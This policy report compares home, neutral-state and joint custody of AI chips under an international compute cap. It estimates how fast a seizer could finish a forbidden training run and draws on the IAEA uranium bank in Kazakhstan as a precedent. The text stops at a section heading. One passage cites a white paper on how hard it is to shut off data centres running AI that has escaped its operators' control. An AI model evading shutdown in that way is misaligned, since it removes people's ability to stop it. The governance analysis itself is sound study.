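# Neutral and Multinational Custody of AI Chips under an International Compute Cap

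## Who holds the AI chips under a compute cap, and what seizure would give

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which do many simple calculations at once, and data centres use them by the thousand. Developers use them for both training and inference. In training, the chips repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model performs well. In inference, they run the finished model to answer questions, write code or do other tasks for users. Most AI chips can do both jobs, so a country with enough chips to run chatbots for its population could also use them to train new models.

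Engineers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one arithmetic step on decimal numbers, and rate a chip by how many it performs per second. A common yardstick is the H100, a data-centre GPU from the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

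A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Most advocates would rather limit what models can do, but they cap computation because it can be calculated before training, while a model's abilities can't be predicted with confidence. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP) and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

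To enforce such a limit, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, but computing hardware is physical and countable, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Small sites may be harder to find than large ones. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a set of notes on an earlier version of the same draft treaty, rates data centres of 100,000 H100-equivalents as easy to find, because of their size and electricity use, and those of 10,000 as probably easy. It lists 1,000 as unclear and says that finding sites below 100 may be quite difficult.

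This is the reason for consolidation, which means gathering chips from many places into a few declared and supervised sites. Under the draft, every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Consolidation would be less necessary if chips could prove their own location and workload remotely, but the notes cite an estimate that versions able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Having fewer sites would also make inspection easier. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that advances in distributed training, where separate data centres work on one model, could let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. Inspectors would then have to watch medium-sized sites as well as giant ones.

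Consolidation also makes the chips more attractive to seize. Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, whereas a hall with 100,000 of them would need hours. At the 2025 price, the chips in that hall would be worth about $3 billion, and their strategic value could be much higher because everyone else would have agreed to stop at the threshold. Companies were building halls of that size without any treaty, but a treaty would also bring the remaining scattered chips into known places and make a short lead worth more than it is in an open race.

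Supporters of consolidation see the same concentration as a safeguard. They worry about breakout, in which a state leaves or violates the agreement and reaches a forbidden capability before others can stop it. Chips in a few known places are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. Both effects are real, and which is stronger depends a good deal on who has physical access to the chips.

### Title, possession, use and the off switch

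Suppose a Japanese company buys 20,000 chips and installs them in a data center in Iceland, where a Brazilian hospital network rents them over the internet. The company has title, meaning that it legally owns the chips and can sell them or sue for them. Physical possession lies with whoever guards the data center and ultimately with the Icelandic state. The hospitals have the use of the chips, which run their programs. A fourth power belongs to anyone who can stop the chips by cutting the electricity, sending a disabling command or, at the extreme, destroying the building.

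Cloud computing already separates the use of a chip from its ownership and its custody, meaning its possession and guarding. *If Anyone Builds It* relies on this separation when it proposes moving small clusters into larger data centres while their owners keep using them remotely. The proposal does not require governments to take ownership of anything. Consolidation can therefore change who has custody of a chip without changing who owns or uses it.

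The United States government could not quickly and lawfully turn off a data centre on its own soil, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper about AI systems that escape their operators' control. If the company refused to act, the government would realistically have to go through the courts. Cutting the grid connection is an unreliable fallback, because data centres have their own generators or batteries, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost grid power. A government breaking a treaty would worry less about the courts, but a foreign government trying to stop it would still have to deal with the on-site power. Some designs would give the off switch to a group of states, which could disable the chips remotely if enough of them agreed.

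A state that wants to carry out a forbidden training run needs possession of the chips or secure access to them. It must also be able to run its own software on them, and everyone else's off switches must fail or be used too late. Legal title to the chips helps it little. Seizure here means bringing about all three conditions in violation of the agreement.

### Four kinds of seizure

The host state can seize the chips most easily because they are on its territory. It can send in police, expel the inspectors and order the operators to keep working. But the owner may have cut off the software and passwords, and the engineers who know how to run a large training job may have left the country.

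An owner has the opposite problem if its chips are abroad. It has the engineers, the software and probably a good legal claim, but it doesn't control the site. It can demand the chips back, but even if the host releases them, shipping them and installing them somewhere with enough power would be slow and visible. Scher and colleagues would also require 14 days' notice and the treaty body's approval before any transfer. The owner could instead run a forbidden job over its usual remote connection, but the people on site could stop it by cutting the power. If the chips are on the owner's own territory, the owner is also the host, so it faces neither obstacle and need only shut the inspectors out.

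At a joint facility, which several states own and operate together, the danger is that a partner quits. If the site is in that partner's country, quitting amounts to seizure by the host, except that the host's staff already know the plant well from working in it. If the site is elsewhere, the partner can withdraw its staff and claim its share of the hardware, which resembles an owner recalling its chips. In both cases, the partner keeps the experience its staff gained.

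An invader can seize the chips without the other parties' consent, but it won't have their help in running them. The hall it captures may have damaged cooling, no staff and wiped disks. The invader may not even want to use the chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who only want to harm a rival, and wrecking a hall does that as well as capturing it. The owners lose the same amount either way, but a wrecked hall can't be used to train a forbidden model.

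### How long a seizer would need

The danger in a seizure is largely a question of time: can the new holder finish a forbidden training run before others react? A simple formula gives a first answer. The time to threshold is

T = C / (n × f × u)

where C is the forbidden training size in FLOP, n is the number of chips, f is the speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u is the share of that speed which the chips achieve in practice. This share is always below one, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

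At 40% utilisation, each H100-equivalent delivers 0.4 × 990 trillion, or 396 trillion, operations a second, so a site with 100,000 of them delivers about 4 × 10^19. The site would take about 25,000 seconds, or 7 hours, to perform 10^24 operations, and about 29 days to perform 10^26.

A negotiator would want to ask the question the other way round. If the other parties need a time R to notice a seizure, agree on what to do and do it, how large may any one site be? Setting T equal to R and solving for the number of chips gives

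n = C / (R × f × u)

With a three-day response time, the largest tolerable site has about 9,700 chips if the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, and about 970,000 if it is 10^26 FLOP.

| Forbidden training size | Time to threshold with 100,000 H100-equivalents | Largest site if others need three days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 9,700 chips |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days | 97,000 chips |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 970,000 chips |

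The three days are an assumption, and an optimistic one if the response needs a vote or a court order. An open seizure is at least obvious, but a quiet one requires inspectors to travel to the site first. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours of an international airport.

The values of f and u are also open to argument. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. The formula gives the same result with their assumptions of 50% utilisation and the 8-bit number format, in which an H100 runs about twice as fast as in the 16-bit one. They call these parameters realistic but optimistic. These assumptions would divide every time in the table by 2.5, so the 7 hours would fall to under 3. The largest tolerable site for 10^24 FLOP would fall from 9,700 chips to about 3,900.

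### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the forbidden run begins at the moment of seizure. In practice, the seizer would first have to restore power, replace software, repair damage and bring in data. If this causes a delay D, the time left for computing is R minus D. If restarting takes two of the three days, the largest tolerable site for 10^24 FLOP triples, to about 29,000 chips. If it takes longer than the response, the size of the site no longer matters for this purpose. A treaty might therefore do better to make chips hard to restart than to make sites small. One option that Scher and Thiergart find promising is to wire the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Such a site can still answer text queries efficiently but cannot train a large model until somebody rewires it.

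A state that seized the chips would also need skilled people to use them. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world can contribute to frontier AI research. The same hall of chips would therefore be worth more to the United States or China, which have plenty of these people, than to a small host state, which may have very few.

Other omissions make the danger greater than the table suggests. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of about threefold a year. On that trend, if a site of 9,700 chips is tolerable when the treaty is signed, the tolerable size should fall to about 3,200 a year later and 1,100 the year after. Progress can also be sudden. They quote an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving on its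 own. The draft treaty restricts AI research largely for this reason, but no one knows how well such a restriction would hold.

If the seizer already has m working chips elsewhere and can link them to the captured ones, the largest tolerable site shrinks by m chips. A state with 5,000 undeclared H100-equivalents would lower the limit from 9,700 to 4,700, and a state with 9,700 would already have enough without seizing any.

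A seizer also does not have to start from nothing, because many developers have published their models' parameters and anyone can train those models further. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the treaty, and 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation would pass it in 42 minutes. If the seizer already has a model that is dangerous to run, it needs no training time, since the captured chips can run copies of it as soon as they are working. The formula does not apply in that case, and a treaty would have to control inference as well.

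Some of these omissions raise the estimate and others lower it, so the actual time could be more or less than 7 hours. The formula is more reliable for comparisons. All else equal, a site ten times larger gives a seizer the same result in a tenth of the time.

### Why the choice of threshold matters so much

The threshold, C, affects the answer more than anything else in the calculation. If C is 10^26 FLOP and there are three days to respond, a treaty could tolerate sites of nearly a million chips, and the state they were in would hardly matter for a quick training run. If C is 10^24 FLOP, even a site of 10,000 chips is slightly too large for the same response time.

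Recent evidence from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, weakens the case for the higher number. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article about ways to measure and limit the pace of AI development. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported from his figures that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that these included some models that had advanced the frontier, and that some had used much less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

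A ban on training above 10^26 FLOP would therefore have permitted most of the Claude models of 2026. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower their threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25. That threshold determines which developers are regulated and doesn't ban any training, but the same reasoning applies to a cap. If a cap is meant to prevent models from surpassing about the 2026 level, C has to be lower than 10^26, and the size of a tolerable site shrinks in proportion.

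How much lower is less certain. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the figures "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. The user Vladimir_Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of the strongest models, took about 3 × 10^26. At that size, the site of 100,000 chips would need 88 days. But the same user estimated that newer methods save a factor of about three, which would reduce the compute needed to repeat the model to 10^26 and the time to 29 days. These are an outsider's estimates, but they suggest that a threshold that looks safe when diplomats choose it may be loose by the time they ratify it.

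*AI 2040*, a scenario and policy proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the vulnerability of chips as a deterrent. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". Such deterrence works only if each side can reach the other's chips before a forbidden run is over, so it too depends on the ratio of C to n and on where the chips are.

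There are three main positions on who should hold the chips. The first is to leave them in their owners' countries, under inspection, as Scher and colleagues' draft does. No foreign host could then take them, but the states with the best engineers and the most to gain from a breakout would already have them. The second is to place them in a neutral state that is not a main rival in AI and that the rivals can accept. This takes the chips away from the states most able to exploit them, but it requires trusting a government that may be weak or may change. The third is a joint facility, under a treaty or a shared company, where partners watch each other from the inside, though it would still stand on some state's territory. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions a similar idea, neutral data centres that the parties build and physically secure together, but for sensitive verification work rather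 than for storing the world's chips.

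## The case for keeping chips in their owners' countries

Home custody requires the least of the countries that own the chips. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each country gathers its chips into declared sites inside its own jurisdiction and lets foreign inspectors in. In a post on LessWrong, their team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes the resulting clusters as "domestically controlled". Other supporters of home custody, who have no treaty in mind, want the chips on their own soil or that of close allies because they expect the countries that host AI infrastructure to have the most say in how AI develops.

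### Home custody under foreign inspection

The draft begins as a deal between the United States and China that other countries can join later, according to MIRI's *Summary*. The two states form an Executive Council, which decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council coordinates inspections, keeps the records and proposes changes to the technical rules. Either council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

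Article V gives countries 120 days to consolidate clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, which is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. By the same deadline, each country must give the technical body a register of these clusters. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. The country must update it at least every 90 days. The consolidated sites must be within reach of an airport and few enough for inspectors to cover, and the technical body can tell a country to consolidate further.

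The 14-day notice rule for transfers applies even within one country, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Otherwise a country could write off broken chips and secretly repair them.

Most of the chips would stay where they are, in private hands. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can become monitored sites after a security refit, while clusters below 1,000 would have to move. Governments could buy the chips in these small clusters, or offer cheap electricity to owners who bring them in voluntarily. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could also use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation.

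An appendix to the draft lists the work in order, starting with the clusters that could complete a forbidden training run soonest. The training times below use the draft's optimistic assumptions about chip speed.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Monitoring or registration by | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | Less than 28 hours |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 28 hours to 12 days |
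| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 12 to 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 117 days to 2 years |

The last row seems to conflict with Article V, which gives countries 120 days for every covered cluster. The appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters, presumably because they are the hardest to find. The discrepancy is tolerable as far as seizure is concerned, because a cluster of that size would need at least four months to reach the threshold unless somebody linked it to others.

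The draft presumes approval for chip transfers between member countries and denial for exports to non-members. For a transfer between members, the two governments arrange the route and handover with the technical body. The Japanese company with chips in Iceland could therefore leave them there if both countries had joined. But no article requires a country to send its chips abroad while it remains a member.

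Scher and colleagues also expect consolidation to deter cheating, because gathered chips are easier to disable. A state has less reason to cheat if it expects others to disable its chips before it can finish.

Home governments are also well placed to gather the chips. They can make owners report their clusters, demand sales records from distributors, question the technicians who build data centres and send the police after smugglers. A foreign custodian would have none of these powers and would have to rely on the owner's government to use them.

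### What the inspectors would do

Article VII provides for continuous checks at the declared sites. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments that measure a hall's power use, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips are computing, and the technical body could have jobs rerun to check those declarations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If the available methods can't rule out forbidden work, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off.

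The nuclear industry already operates under inspection on this scale. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities worldwide.

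Counting chips is easier than finding out what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections to locate chips could start immediately, provided that inspectors get into the data centres. Verifying the AI work done there would take longer, but according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), countries could probably do it within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could use for computations without revealing their secrets. Until something like this exists, many chips may fall under the draft's fallback, which is to switch them off.

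The draft is more lenient toward military and intelligence data centres, which could have more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors less freely. Scher and colleagues include this exception to make the agreement acceptable to governments, but they concede that it could do harm if countries see it as unfair. The exception is also a problem for a treaty meant to address the risk of seizure, because it would give foreign inspectors the least access to the sites under the most direct government control.

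### Home or allied custody for strategic advantage

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, makes the strategic case for keeping chips at home. A government can tax a data centre on its own soil, inspect it and make its operator work with local companies. In a crisis, it doesn't have to worry that a foreign provider will cut off its armed forces. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing supply would give a country or bloc real leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. They compare that leverage to the power of the oil exporters in OPEC.

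Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to have that leverage. Authoritarian governments could use AI for surveillance and repression, and they are also more likely to hide failures, which raises the risk of a catastrophic accident. In 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters and China had 14%. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues don't think the United States can build everything it needs at home, because electricity is scarce and local opposition is growing. They recommend a loose network of democratic partners and warn against relying too heavily on the Gulf monarchies, which have close ties to China and are in a volatile region.

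One study modelled the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries to learn what makes a country attractive to investors. The model covers construction, equipment, electricity, taxes and revenue over twelve years. Delay was the most expensive obstacle tested. An extra year before opening would cost an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its total value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million, and losing the usual state tax breaks $338 million. Land and labour matter less, because chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere.

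The United Arab Emirates came first in the ranking, with about 22 months from project approval to first operation. The United States came second with 24 months, and Germany came last with 42. A further year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India, and a long war in the Gulf could push the Emirates down to sixth.

These figures are approximate because the model relies mostly on public data, uses construction times that are partly a matter of judgement, and assumes the same revenue in every country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put more weight on the trends than on any one figure.

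They were also modelling a race to build, without a cap on training, but their numbers give a rough idea of what an owner would lose by moving chips abroad. They estimate that a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. If packing, shipping and reinstalling the chips took three months, the owner would forgo up to $600 million, on top of the cost of a new building. A cap could lower or raise these earnings, since it would end the largest training runs but might make the remaining chips scarcer. Owners would avoid this loss if their large data centres stayed in place.

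### The risks of hosting abroad

Brookings sets out four risks of putting American AI infrastructure in other countries, the first of which is theft. Spies or disloyal employees could take chips, software, training data or a model's parameters, and a thief with the parameters has the finished model without having to train it. An H100 is small enough to smuggle, while the much larger processors made by the American company Cerebras are harder to steal.

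Chips held abroad are subject to foreign law, which may allow the host government to demand data from an operator or make it change its operations. Even a close ally's laws may not suit American interests. Owners can also come to depend on foreign data centres over time, and because these are expensive to replace, a host could use them as leverage in a diplomatic dispute. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* describes how, in such a dispute, Gulf governments could freeze payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips.

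The last risk is physical attack. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf. The host can promise to respect the owner's rights, but as Brookings points out, no agreement with the host can guarantee the buildings' safety.

Brookings considers which work can go to which country, and under what conditions, rather than rejecting all foreign hosting. A compute cap would change some of the answers. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would also enter American data centres, so keeping chips at home wouldn't remove the danger of theft. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. If the United States needed a foreign government's cooperation to use its chips, American planners would consider that dependency a vulnerability, but Chinese planners would find it reassuring.

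The allied version of home custody offers a little of this reassurance. The United States could not send police into a data centre in Canada or Finland unless the local government agreed or chose not to intervene. Spreading chips over many allies also limits what any one host could take. A Biden administration export rule, which the Trump administration rescinded, would have let each trusted American company place up to 7% of its computing capacity in any one of a broad group of countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A Chinese negotiator would still have to assume that America's allies might help the United States in a crisis. Allied custody makes sense as a way of winning a competition, but it has most of the weaknesses of keeping the chips in the United States as a basis for a cap that both rivals can trust.

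### If the home state breaks out

Home custody leaves a country's whole stock of chips within reach of its own government, and the American and Chinese governments are among those best able to use them. The Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The Carnegie Endowment counts each of these as about 2.5 H100s, so the site has some 250,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, it would perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours.

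Scher and colleagues raise this objection and write that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity for a breakout. They propose keeping the chips because people would otherwise lose the benefits of existing AI. They are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would stop "rogue states". Their optimism rests on provisions for disabling chips, limiting production and taking protective action.

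The provision for disabling chips is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The remote deactivation foreseen in Article VII would let the Executive Council turn chips off if it could not verify compliance. Existing chips would need new hardware or a refit, and Scher and colleagues hope that a refit would take one or two years once inspectors are tracking the chips. Even then, the council acts by consensus and its initial members are the United States and China, so on a literal reading each could veto an order to disable its own chips. The consensus rule also applies to challenge inspections, the short-notice visits to suspected sites, though both powers would work well enough against a third country.

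Production limits work slowly. Article VI allows the council to restrict the number of new AI chips each year, so that countries can replace old ones and expand modestly but can't stockpile for a breakout. But the limits leave existing chips in place, and a government could use those to break out this year without waiting for next year's supply.

The draft also tries to make withdrawal safe. A country must give a year's notice before it withdraws, and during that year it must either transfer its covered clusters to council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. In its post on LessWrong, MIRI calls departing members an "outsized risk", because the coalition would hold most of the world's AI hardware. A country that followed these rules would leave without the means to break out, but a government that had already decided to break out would be unlikely to give a year's notice.

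The last and most serious part of the reply is protective action. Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project may act against it without first getting the council's permission. Except in an emergency, the member must try sanctions and diplomacy before force. It may then sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The other members promise not to treat a measured response as aggression, and the council reviews it afterwards. Consolidation makes protective action easier because every member would know from inspections and its own intelligence where the large sites are.

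The difficulty is that a forbidden run could finish before the ordinary dispute procedure does. A country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but by the draft's figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete such a run in 28 hours. A site would need fewer than about 2,300 H100-equivalents for the run to take longer than five days. Members can skip the procedure in an emergency, but someone would still have to order a cyberattack or an air strike on a rival power within hours.

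The precedents that Scher and colleagues give offer little reassurance that a country would not retaliate. They include the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China do. A government that had just broken the agreement might also break its promise not to retaliate.

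The reply is stronger if dangerous models require far more compute than the legal limit. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms, so a government that exceeds the limit after three hours doesn't necessarily have a dangerous model yet. If such a model needed 10^27 FLOP, training it at the Abilene site would take almost four months, which is long enough for sabotage, sanctions or a strike to matter. A government that could link a million H100-equivalents would cut that to about a month. However, nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and better algorithms would reduce the amount.

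Letting both rivals keep their own chips might also deter violations. If China broke the agreement, for example, the United States could start its own training at once. But MIRI counts this ability among the dangers, because states that doubt they can stop a violator may abandon the agreement and use their own chips to join the race it was meant to prevent.

The draft's answer to breakout is therefore fairly convincing for most countries, because the United States and China could together pressure or disarm them. For those two, it depends on how willing each is to attack the other. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention that key AI infrastructure could be moved to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. They kept this stronger measure out of the draft, which they say "sticks to minimal deterrence methods".

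## The case for a neutral host state, and the uranium bank in Kazakhstan

If the United States or China broke the cap with chips on its own soil, the other might have to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country to stop it. If both countries instead kept their chips in a third state that was not a main rival in AI, officials there could stop a forbidden training run by cutting the power.

### Why a third country might be safer

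The host would have the easiest access to the chips, so the case for neutral custody depends partly on how little it could do with them if it seized them. A country with no frontier AI programme is short of skilled people, and it probably also lacks the software, the prepared data and another large cluster to link to the seized one. It could hire or steal some of this, but a host starting from nothing might need months to prepare for a large training run.

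The owners have the engineers but would be far from their chips. A government that wants to misuse chips at home can shut out the inspectors, blame a technical fault or a security alert, and leave the other parties arguing over whether it has broken the agreement. To reach chips in a third state, it would have to send troops across a border or force the host to hand over the chips. The host would have its own reasons to resist. An invasion would also be hard to explain away, and even countries that care little about compute limits may object to it.

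Neutral custody also deals with withdrawal better than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which relies on a departing country to hand over or disable its own chips. Under neutral custody, the country would have already sent its chips abroad while relations were still good.

A host with a small AI sector could still sell access to one of the rivals, which would bring the engineers and software that the host lacks. Together they would be about as dangerous as a rival with chips at home, and a secret bargain is harder to spot than an invasion. The host could also profit without running the chips, by threatening one rival that it would release them to the other. So besides having a small AI sector, a host should depend on good relations with both rivals and have a lot to lose by cheating either.

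Even then, the owners would be relying on the host's promise. Governments have broken such promises under political pressure, as the disputes over the Eurodif enrichment company and Russia's frozen reserves suggest, and a small host may be unable to defend the site. But Kazakhstan, at least, has made a detailed agreement to hold uranium that belongs to an international body.

### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

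Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium (LEU), which contains a few per cent of the isotope uranium-235. The plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also make material for bombs. A country that fears losing its foreign fuel supply therefore has a legitimate reason to build a plant that will worry its neighbours. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspection agency, keeps a reserve of LEU in Kazakhstan to give countries less reason to build their own plants.

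According to the IAEA, a member state may buy from the reserve only as a last resort, when it can't get LEU on the market, from another government or by any other means. The buyer must also have, and be complying with, a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places its nuclear material under IAEA inspection.

The project began in 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, pledged $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett. The pledge depended on the IAEA approving the bank and on others contributing $100 million. The European Union, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United States supplied the matching funds, according to NTI's *IAEA Board Approves Agreement for Hosting the IAEA's LEU Fuel Bank*. In 2015 the IAEA expected the total of about $150 million to pay for setting up the bank and running it for at least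 ten years. By 2021 it expected the money to last until 2036, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, written for the agency.

The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan volunteered to host it in July 2011. In his *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement*, Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, called the country well suited because it was the world's largest uranium producer and had long experience with nuclear technology. He also praised it for giving up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Kazakhstan's energy minister also cited its non-nuclear status as a reason for the choice, according to Kazinform's *Kazakh Parliament ratifies agreement on IAEA Low Enriched Uranium Bank*.

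The site chosen for the uranium bank was the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the north-eastern city of Oskemen, which had handled nuclear material for more than 60 years. Kazakhstan could look after the uranium competently but had no plant that could enrich it further. Similarly, a neutral host for AI chips would need to have people who can run large data centres but no laboratory that can train frontier models. There may be few such countries, because running data centres and training models require overlapping skills.

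Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the bank also needed the consent of neighbouring countries. In June 2015, the IAEA's board approved a transit agreement with Russia on the same day as the agreement with Kazakhstan, and the agency concluded another with China. The first 32 cylinders of LEU, from the French company Orano, went by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Kazakhstan. They arrived in October 2019 after a journey of more than four weeks (IAEA, 2019). Kazakhstan's state company Kazatomprom delivered the other 28 cylinders on 10 December 2019. *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2019) notes that a Russian plant had enriched Kazatomprom's uranium.

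The uranium bank received its first delivery almost nine years after the board's decision, while Scher and colleagues' draft gives countries 120 days to gather their chips. A chip site could be ready sooner, since chips don't leak toxic gas and wouldn't need a nuclear licence, and nobody was in a great hurry to fill the bank. Still, the IAEA and Kazakhstan spent four of the nine years negotiating before they signed anything. Unless governments prepare a host agreement and a site well in advance, neutral custody could begin only some time after countries had gathered their chips at home.

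The bank is still in place. *Kazakhstan Highlights New Stage of Nuclear Development at IAEA Conference* (Omirgazy, 2026) reports that a Kazakh official cited it at the IAEA's General Conference in September 2026 as part of the country's contribution to fuel security. That year, Kazakhstan and the IAEA also signed a plan for closer cooperation until 2036. The host state agreement completes its first ten-year term at the end of January 2027 and renews automatically unless one side gave notice a year earlier. The new plan suggests that neither side wants to end the agreement.

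### What Kazakhstan promised

The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed the agreement in August 2015, and it took effect on 31 January 2017. The IAEA's *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017) reproduces the text in French.

The IAEA owns the uranium and, under Article IV, also has control and legal possession of it, although Kazakhstan provides the building where it is stored. The same article protects the uranium from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other interference, whether by the government, the courts or the legislature. Parliament therefore can't lawfully nationalise it, and a creditor who wins a case against the IAEA can't have a court seize the cylinders to collect the debt.

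Article IV also makes the bank inviolable, so nobody may enter without the consent of the IAEA's director general, except Kazakh regulators carrying out inspections, the operator doing its contracted work, and Kazakh authorities responding to an emergency. The emergency exception is broad because it covers a danger or threat that requires immediate action, and the agreement doesn't define either term. The operator must record every such entry and report it to the IAEA as soon as possible.

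Apart from these protections, Kazakh law applies at the bank and Kazakh courts have jurisdiction over what happens there, so the site is not foreign territory. Kazakhstan has to provide a licensed operator at all times, and if the operator goes out of business, the government must make sure someone else takes over. Kazakh police guard the perimeter. The IAEA's staff may enter whenever they need to, though Kazakhstan can send an escort. The agency may also put its own locks and seals on its property.

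Article XIV comes closest to addressing seizure. It lets the IAEA install equipment to ensure the uranium is safe from unauthorised removal, sabotage and forcible seizure, but this equipment can only raise an alarm. Kazakhstan remains responsible for security, and the agreement gives the IAEA no guards of its own.

The IAEA pays one euro a year for storage. Kazakhstan bears the actual costs, including electricity, heating and local staff, while the IAEA pays for the uranium, its transport and its own monitoring. The rules on moving the bank are more detailed:

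| Reason for moving | Who pays |
|---|---|
| The IAEA wants another site in Kazakhstan | IAEA |
| Kazakhstan wants another site in Kazakhstan | Kazakhstan |
| The agreement expires or both sides agree to end it | IAEA |
| The IAEA breaks the agreement and Kazakhstan ends it | IAEA |
| Kazakhstan breaks the agreement and the IAEA ends it | Kazakhstan |

Kazakhstan could thus decline to renew the agreement without giving a reason, and leave the IAEA to pay for moving the uranium elsewhere. If one side commits a serious breach, the other can end the agreement, but only after a year's notice.

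Disputes go to three arbitrators. Each side picks one, and those two choose the third. If a side fails to appoint its arbitrator within six months, or the first two can't agree on a third within another six, the president of the International Court of Justice appoints the missing arbitrator. An uncooperative government could therefore delay the start of the case by about a year, which is tolerable for uranium stored in steel cylinders.

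### How much the bank proves

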